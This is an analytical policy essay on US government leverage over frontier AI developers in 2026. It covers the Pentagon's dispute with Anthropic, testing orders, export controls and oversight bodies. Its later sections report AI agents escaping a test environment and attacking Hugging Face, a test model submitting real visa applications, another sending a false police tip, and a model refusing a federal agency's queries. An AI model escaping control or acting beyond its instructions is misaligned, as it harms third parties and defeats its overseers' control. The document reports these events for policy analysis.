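The Foundation also objected on security grounds. The Energy Department suffered 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014, Russian intelligence got into its business networks in 2020, and foreign hackers breached a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons in July 2025. This record is a good argument against sending weights to the department. It also bears on Aschenbrenner's case for a government project, which assumes that the government would guard secrets better than the companies do, though he wanted a site far more isolated than an ordinary federal network.

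### Ackerman's case for confiscation

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the government should take the AI companies. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so on November 2 he published *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), where he says that the owners should get nothing. He considers AI a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few untrustworthy men, and he sees its ownership as a question of sovereignty. He wants the American left to become comfortable with taking industries from their owners, and he names the Defense Production Act as the means.

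The Defense Production Act is a weak tool for this purpose because the power to requisition property in the original 1950 version lapsed in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Even if Congress passed a new law, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for any private property it took. OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost around $2.1 trillion at their most recent valuations.

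Ackerman's argument matters more as a sign of where opinion on the left may go than as a plan. He starts from alarm that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the security state to take the lead.

### What different shares let a government decide

The kinds of rights in these deals and proposals differ a great deal, and few of them have anything to do with training runs:

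| Right | What the government can decide | When training starts and stops? | Acquires the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue (chip sales to China) | Nothing inside the company | No | No |
| Passive stake (Intel) | When to sell its shares | No | No |
| Voting stake of 5% to 10% | A small part of votes on directors and mergers | No | No |
| One board seat | One vote on budgets, large contracts and executives | No, though it would learn of plans early | No |
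| Golden share (U.S. Steel) | Vetoes over a fixed list of decisions | Only if the list covers training, and then only to block | No |
| Half the shares and board (Sanders) | Can block anything that needs a vote | In part | Only if the board agrees |
| Majority stake | Who runs the company | Yes, through the board | Probably, since the board could approve a transfer |

A small voting stake would give the government little control over a company, because shareholders elect directors and approve mergers but don't manage the business. It would give almost no control at some companies, such as Google and Meta, where the founders hold special shares with ten votes each and so have most of the votes whatever the government buys.

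A board seat would mainly give the government information. A director sees plans for the next computing cluster and can ask about safety tests, which is roughly what Biden's reporting rule made companies disclose. But directors owe duties to all shareholders, including confidentiality, so a government appointee could not freely pass on what they learned.

Half of the board seats would not be enough on their own to halt a training run, because the motion would fail if the directors split evenly, and the managers would carry on. Sanders's appointees could refuse to approve the budget for the next cluster, or persuade one other director to join them, but stopping a run already under way would be harder. The public's 50% stake would also fall just short of the majority at which IAPS classes a lab as a government lab.

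The golden share is the most useful of these for a government that wants control, because its power depends on the list of vetoes, not the size of the government's stake. The U.S. Steel list covers headquarters, plants and jobs. A list for an AI developer might cover sales to foreign buyers, publication of model weights, or training runs above a certain size. The last veto would let officials block a large run but not order the company to start one, so the government would meet only part of the first condition.

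None of these rights automatically meets the second condition, because owning shares in a company doesn't give the shareholder ownership of what the company makes. The government would need a contract or a law that gives it a copy of the model to use as it likes. Many of the administration's deals already combine shares with supply agreements, so it could conceivably combine a golden share that lets it veto training with an agreement to deliver each finished model. This would closely resemble the pair of laws that Anderson-Samways and Delaney thought could pass their test together. But the shares would be convenient rather than necessary, since officials could write both terms into a defense contract.

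### Whether shares lead to control

A stake could still make it easier for the government to take control later. Once officials have negotiated terms with a company, they can ask for more the next time it needs a permit, a license or a rescue, and each deal that goes unchallenged in court makes the next one look normal. The government's stake in Intel is supposedly passive, but its warrant would penalize the company for one decision the government dislikes.

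Ownership also gives the government a reason to leave the companies alone. Halting a training run for three months, the decision in Aschenbrenner's example, would probably reduce the value of the public's shares. If a wealth fund paid every household a yearly dividend from AI profits, millions of voters would have a direct interest in keeping those profits high. A government that held 5% of every developer would also have little financial reason to merge them.

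The administration has influenced companies it owned no shares in at least as much as those it partly owned. Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign before the government owned any of the company. In late 2026, according to CBS News, the White House was instrumental in returning Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia, in which the government held no stake.

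## Government pressure on Anthropic and the June 2026 order on pre-release testing

Between February and June 2026, federal officials threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its models without restrictions, tried to cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors, and made it withdraw its two newest models, all without the government owning a share of the company. In May and June, Trump also abandoned one plan for testing frontier models before release and signed a milder one. These episodes are a better test of the private-led strategy than policy documents, because each time the government wanted something that companies resisted.

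### The contract and the two refused uses

Anthropic was an established military supplier when the dispute began. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defense agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

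Military and intelligence users had their own version of Claude, Claude Gov, on looser terms than commercial customers. They could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits because it could not see how the military used Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivering it.

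In the fall of 2025, during talks about a new deployment of Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI made possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

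Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If the Pentagon and Anthropic both meant what they said, they disagreed only about who should decide on such uses.

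The Pentagon had a reasonable case on that point. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's executives had told officials in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. No commander would want to make that call during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that if the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology, this creates uncertainty in operations. Anthropic answered that it had never objected to a particular operation and that the limits were narrow and known in advance.

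### The ultimatum and the blacklist

At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

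The two threats contradict each other, because a supply chain risk is a supplier too dangerous to buy from, while the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the company's case in San Francisco, later counted the contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump posted a message ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. Taken literally, the ban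 would have covered the cloud companies that host Claude, because they also sell to the Pentagon.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth therefore had a replacement supplier, which probably helps to explain why he chose to blacklist Anthropic rather than compel it to cooperate.

The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies dropped Claude within days. The nuclear weapons agency inside the Energy Department issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

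Officials kept negotiating anyway. On March 2, Michael signed a four-page memorandum that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On March 4, the day the company received its formal notice, he emailed Amodei about a revised contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts:

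| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes, the danger must come from an adversary who might sabotage a system | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, September 25 |
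| Position in late November 2026 | Unlawful, and a permanent injunction bars its use | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. Lawyers immediately disagreed about whether her injunction covered the designation under the 2018 law, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that some thought it did not. On April 8, while the United States was fighting Iran, the appeals court refused to suspend that designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

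MeriTalk reported that from April, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and military contractors could use Claude on anything except Pentagon work. These restrictions were far narrower than those Trump and Hegseth had ordered in February.

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had stopped relying on its most alarming allegation, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

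Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using its products, because the company had not shown that he lacked the authority. The Pentagon also remained free to choose another supplier, but officials could not use the government's power to ruin Anthropic for speaking out.

The appeals court was much more deferential. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake. As evidence, it relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that lives could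 be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Lin had looked at what appear to be the same incidents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the refusals. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but before the blacklisting Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

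The majority's reasoning could also apply to other developers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. Every frontier developer trains its own models and replaces them with new ones, so if the ruling stands, the Pentagon will have wide freedom to exclude any of them over terms it dislikes. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 law as also requiring malicious intent.

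### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, filed a brief in support. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision before finding reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On November 18, the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

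The full court had not announced a decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected it to take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

Michael held to his position on November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, when he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than the two restrictions in the court record. He also said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply chain activities.

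The rest of the government was friendlier to Anthropic. The company briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before offering it to outside organizations in April, and then gave agencies access. On April 17, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together, seven weeks after Trump had said the government would never do business with the company again. Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment". In October the Energy Department's Genesis Mission accepted Anthropic's pledge, seven months after the department had stopped work involving Claude.

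The Pentagon never obtained Claude without the two restrictions, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon business by keeping them. Hegseth remained a customer, though he made threats that no ordinary customer could make. If he had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have had to supply a model on the government's terms, which would have moved him toward the role of director.

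The dispute also bears on the second half of the IAPS test, which is whether the government can use its copy of a model as it wishes. Claude Gov already ran on systems where Anthropic could not change it, so only the contract kept the Pentagon from using it as it wished. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" comes much closer to meeting this half than Anthropic did, though it still chooses what to train and, by OpenAI's account of its own contracts, which models to hand over.

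### From a 90-day window to a voluntary 30 days

Meanwhile, the government was trying to see new models before the public did. CAISI's voluntary tests already focused on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In 2026, xAI, Google and Microsoft joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the testing agreements. The Cairo Review reported that the Commerce Department took down its page announcing the expansion shortly after publishing it, and the Review took the removal as a sign of how sensitive the subject was inside the administration.

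Trump planned to go further on May 21 by signing an executive order with a 90-day review window, but he canceled the ceremony hours beforehand. Buntz reports that Musk, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called Trump to argue that the window would slow American labs in the race with China. Trump said he did not like "certain aspects" of the order (Mitchell, 2026, in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that train frontier models, so they had a direct interest in the result.

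On June 2 Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which has three main parts, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order calls for stronger cybersecurity in federal systems and critical infrastructure, sets up voluntary testing of frontier models before release, and tells the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing laws against AI-assisted hacking.

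The testing works as follows:

1. A developer that chooses to take part gives officials access to a model up to 30 days before its release.
2. Officials run classified tests, mainly of the model's hacking abilities.
3. The developer releases the model. It does not need the government's approval, whatever the tests find.

To protect developers, Trump included a clause stating that nothing in that section of the order authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model (UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*). The White House also posted that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation (King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

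Accounts differ on how much else changed. Buntz describes the May draft as nearly identical to the signed order, while Mitchell calls the draft broader. The clearest change is the cut from 90 days to 30, which matters commercially because developers replace their leading models every few months. A three-month wait could use up much of the time when a model is worth the most.

The signed order kept the government in the role of tester, which CAISI already had. The industry prevailed on the terms within hours of a scheduled signing. Officials still gained the President's backing and a fixed period for early access. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) warned clients that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. A later president would inherit classified tests and working relationships, and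 could ask Congress to make participation compulsory.

Trump reportedly gave way to an argument about the race with China, which suggests he backs private companies partly to win that race, not only on principle.

On June 5 Trump signed a second directive, on military use. Buntz reported that it set up a framework to get "the most advanced, secure, and reliable AI systems" to soldiers and intelligence officers and ensure they use them responsibly. The government was acting as a customer, and the directive moved it no closer to controlling how companies build models. The directive is somewhat at odds with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The former officials who supported the company in October made the same point when they cited the Pentagon's interest in Mythos as a sign of what could be lost by excluding Anthropic.

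### The restriction on Fable 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the testing order, his administration took a frontier model off the market. Anthropic had just launched Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology to other countries, to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. According to Fortune (2026), the ban covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

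According to Anthropic's statement, quoted by Willison (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the problem narrow. Amazon's cloud business, which sells access to Claude, had reportedly alerted the government.

EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it responded to the ban on foreign users by switching off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The government's power to cause a worldwide shutdown depended partly on how Anthropic ran its service, since a company that had verified its customers' nationalities could have kept selling to Americans.

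This was the first known use of export controls of this kind, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It did not contradict Trump's order of June 2, since his promise not to require licenses applied only to powers under that section. But the promise gave developers little protection, because officials who had just given up preclearance could still use an older law to stop the distribution of a finished model without a hearing or an explanation.

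The restriction lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department ended it on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's announcement, which Willison quoted, mentioned no conditions, though the company may have agreed to some in private.

The government had acted as a gatekeeper, a stronger form of control than the Pentagon's blacklist or the testing order. Anthropic complied the same evening, but it ultimately prevailed, getting both models back in under three weeks. The ban on non-citizen staff came closer than anything else that year to interfering with development, because it kept some of Anthropic's own employees from using its best models. However, it did not require the company to stop training models.

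Anthropic did want officials to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Six weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan proposed such a process in the FRONTIER Act. The bill is in line with the Cairo Review, which describes cloud providers, labs, spy agencies and the White House as having improvised a decision in June, and predicts that the confusion will strengthen the case for formal review and clearer authority.

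### Coercion or retreat

The Cairo Review takes these events as evidence of soft nationalization. They also support the opposite reading, that officials overreached and had to back down. The fate of each threat and measure helps in judging between the two:

| Threat or measure | Date in 2026 | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act order to supply Claude | February 24 | Threatened, with no public sign that officials used it |
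| Ban on Claude in all federal agencies | February 27 | Lin suspended it in March and ruled against it in August |
| Ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | February 27 | The same |
| Designation under Title 10 | March 3 | The same |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | March 3 | In force, with a rehearing request pending |
| 90-day review of new models | May 21 | Trump dropped it before signing |
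| Voluntary access for up to 30 days | June 2 | In force |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12 | The Commerce Department lifted them on June 30 |

Only two of the eight were still in force. One governed what the Pentagon and its contractors bought for military work, and the other depended on the companies' consent. Every attempt to go further had failed, lapsed or become subject to a court order.

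Even a temporary measure can put pressure on other companies, however. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared the same treatment as Anthropic. The former officials warned that no company could keep a safety commitment if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could bring a designation. Some of the industry's compliance with the Pentagon's terms came before this pressure, though. Hegseth said in February, before he had punished anyone, that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

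The damage to Anthropic was also smaller than the company had feared. Its revenue grew rapidly, and investors bought its shares eagerly in November, while the Pentagon was still excluding it. This was partly because Lin's injunction had kept the wider bans from taking full effect. If officials had been able to enforce the February orders for six months, there would be a much stronger case that the coercion succeeded.

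Officials had more success blocking Anthropic than commanding it. At least for a time, they refused to buy from the company and stopped it from distributing a model, but they failed to make it supply a model on terms it had rejected. They also made no public attempt to start, stop or direct a training run at any company. Soft nationalization fairly describes the power to block. Aschenbrenner's Project would also need the power to command, which officials did not gain in any of these cases, so the private-led strategy held.

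Two circumstances in 2026 limit how far this result generalizes. The Pentagon could buy comparable models from other labs. And Mythos, the nearest example of one lab pulling far ahead, did not lead to a confrontation over access, because Anthropic willingly offered it to the government.

The conflict was also small by the forecast's standards. The appeals court deferred to the Pentagon even in a war with Iran where AI was one tool among many. In the crisis Aschenbrenner described, with China believed to have stolen the leading model, judges would probably defer to the government more, making court orders like those that protected Anthropic in March and August harder to get.

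## The federal response to the AI break-ins of summer 2026

The AI break-ins of summer 2026 were closer than the contract dispute with Anthropic to the frightening demonstrations that Aschenbrenner expected to bring the government in, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more break-ins, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

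The federal government had an unusually good opportunity to take more control, because developers had admitted losing control of their own systems and some of their chief executives were asking for rules. By December, it had responded with a voluntary accord, an advisory task force, a coordinating group for prosecutors and a consumer-protection inquiry.

### The White House accord

Trump invited technology executives to lunch on September 29, and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company committed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

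1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
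4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. But the government does not appoint the auditors, and the signatories did not agree on a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the four layers gives a federal official the right to see an auditor's findings. Biden's 2023 order covered fewer safeguards, but it required companies to send safety test results to the Commerce Department.

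Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It might still matter in court, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving the public and could bring such a case against a developer that promised audits and then skipped them. The signatories accepted that lawmakers or regulators might one day make the four layers binding, according to The Western Journal. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

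On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications where the law allows, which is why the new federal bodies have "super intelligence" in their names.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force was something of an afterthought. On the morning of the signing, *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* (Gold, 2026) reported that naming an AI czar and assembling a task force were not clearly among the White House's priorities. Trump announced the task force five days later, with Clayton in charge.

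Its charter includes members besides the four officials who lead it. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth belong, and David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members adopted the charter at their first meeting on October 15. This began the 120-day period for their recommendations, which are therefore due around February 12, 2027.

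They divided the work as follows:

| Task | Who leads it |
|---|---|
| Putting the accord into practice | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director |
| Incident reporting and response | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief |
| Critical infrastructure, such as banks and power | Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office |
| Law enforcement and companies' responsibility | Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman |
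| A study of AI's risks, with the President's science advisers | Sacks |

Choosing Sacks will probably influence the study's conclusions, since he has opposed both a 90-day review of new models and a federal regulator. The members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

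Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term, has pointed to finance as an example to follow. He told The Wall Street Journal that the SEC and the Federal Reserve had worked out risk models with the industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have one, which writes rules and can fine or expel members under SEC supervision. That system works because Congress requires most brokers to join and gives the SEC authority over the organization. Without a similar law for AI, a developer that disliked the rules could leave.

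### Incident reporting

The Force has been most active on incident reporting. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had found a real visa application form on a State Department website when a practice copy failed to load. Between May and August, the model submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticized the delay.

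The Force's leaders responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and warned that they would not tolerate late notice or "a failure to take responsibility". According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said on October 17 that "the American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat", and that developers were responsible if their products hacked websites. He cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards.

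But the leaders had no new law or rule behind their demand. On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued voluntary practical guidance. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine the limits its operator has set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, but an outsider tricking the model into misbehaving is a different kind of event. The agencies also want companies to share near-misses, keep logs that nobody can alter, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system, though the company decides whether it has done enough.

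The main difficulty with any such system, according to Hoefer, is that a candid report of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew would help prevent the next incident but would also help anyone suing or prosecuting the company. At their November 12 meeting, the Force's leaders sought to reassure companies by urging agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and possibly longer, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg presented this as a change from threatening AI companies with penalties to offering them incentives. CNA reported that the administration's statement described the protection as being for operators of critical infrastructure, so it is unclear how far it would extend to AI developers.

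Michael's role is another problem, because he led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and still calls the company a supply chain risk. A developer has little reason to voluntarily report its worst failures to an official who might use them to exclude it from military contracts.

Mandatory reporting would overcome that reluctance and increase federal power. But it would give officials less warning than Biden's rule did, which required companies to tell the Commerce Department about large training runs in advance. An incident report arrives after something has gone wrong, which is often too late to decide whether a run should go ahead.

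### Prosecutors, the FTC and the testing office

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated October 13 and announced it on November 5. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, two senior officials under Attorney General Todd Blanche, lead it. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases, recommend priorities and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It also took over the unit that the department had created in January to challenge state AI laws.

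The memorandum mainly addresses the misuse of American AI by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. That focus is a poor fit for the summer's break-ins, in which the agents acted without instructions from anyone who wanted to commit a crime. Federal hacking law generally requires intent, so it would be hard to prosecute a developer that had only lost control of its own test. Blanche described the group's work as a partnership with Clayton to keep "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

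The FTC's inquiry is a greater threat to the developers. On September 30 an agency official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agency can demand documents and sue. Its cases often end in settlements that require years of outside audits, so the inquiry could make something like the accord's third layer a legal duty without action by Congress.

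The inquiry is weaker evidence of a response to the break-ins for two reasons. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Also, Ferguson, who runs the FTC, is a vice chair of the Force, whose leaders have since asked agencies to go easier on companies that report incidents.

The government added committees without expanding its technical capacity. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The office, which officials have renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets and less than some companies pay a single top researcher. Two former officials said that the White House had recently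 asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference in the center's findings, while others think closer ties to the President could bring it more money.

Moving the center closer to the White House makes some sense as a first step toward the government directing training runs, but keeping its budget at $10 million a year does not, because the government would need many more people who understand those runs.

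| Body or measure | What it can make a developer do |
|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing directly, though a broken promise might support an FTC case |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing on its own authority, since it coordinates and recommends |
| Justice Department task force | Answer civil or criminal cases under existing law |
| FTC inquiry | Hand over documents, and change its practices if it settles or loses in court |
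| Testing center | Nothing, since developers submit models voluntarily |

### The November elections

Congress may go further. In the November 3 elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. More than half the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. But the question combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of electricity prices, so the result is better evidence of public anger at the industry than of what voters want done about frontier models.

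Democrats can start investigations without Trump's agreement. They plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, how federal agencies use AI for surveillance, and why the administration let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Members of both parties have also formed a House caucus on AI safety. They want it to respond rapidly to incidents, assess their causes, and advise Congress on what to do. This would give lawmakers some information about break-ins that does not come through the White House.

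Legislation will be harder. Senate Democrats need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, even if every Democrat voted to override. House Democratic leaders also have not agreed on how to organize the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. Representative Trahan may advance her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act without its Republican co-author.

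The proposals under discussion would make the government a gatekeeper. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reports and the power to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Neither measure would give officials a finished model. The elections also make the large version of Aschenbrenner's Project less likely before January 2029, because a Democratic Congress investigating Trump's dealings with AI companies has little reason to appropriate trillions of dollars for a project under his command.

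### Developers who asked to be slowed

Some developers wanted the government to do more. In September, Amodei warned that people could lose control of AI and called on the industry to pace its development of new models. Altman and Musk backed him. Trump attributed such concerns to "negative forces" and has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

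The accord that followed covers controls and audits, but none of its four layers limits how fast a company may train its next model. Zuckerberg welcomed it as "a significant positive step". Anthropic and OpenAI signed too, but on November 30 their leaders separately renewed the call for tighter rules and pointed to their companies' own decisions to pause testing or releases, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026).

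The two companies' requests were partly self-interested. A company that paused alone would fall behind its competitors, but a rule binding everyone would prevent that. Both companies were also preparing to go public in 2026. But neither asked the government to own or direct it, so granting their requests would have strengthened regulation without creating The Project.

Aschenbrenner expected the labs to join a government effort "voluntarily", under pressure from officials. In 2026 the leading companies offered to accept binding rules, and the President turned them down. His refusal is evidence against the idea that alarming events quickly create demand for control in Washington. But it also means that the main obstacle to stronger federal powers is the President's opposition, not company resistance. He could change his position in a week, as he has on tariffs.

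The companies also made some of the decisions that Aschenbrenner wanted officials to make. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). In Aschenbrenner's example of a delayed training run, the decision was so hard because of a report that China had stolen the model, but OpenAI's managers were not weighing such a report.

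### Was the shock too small?

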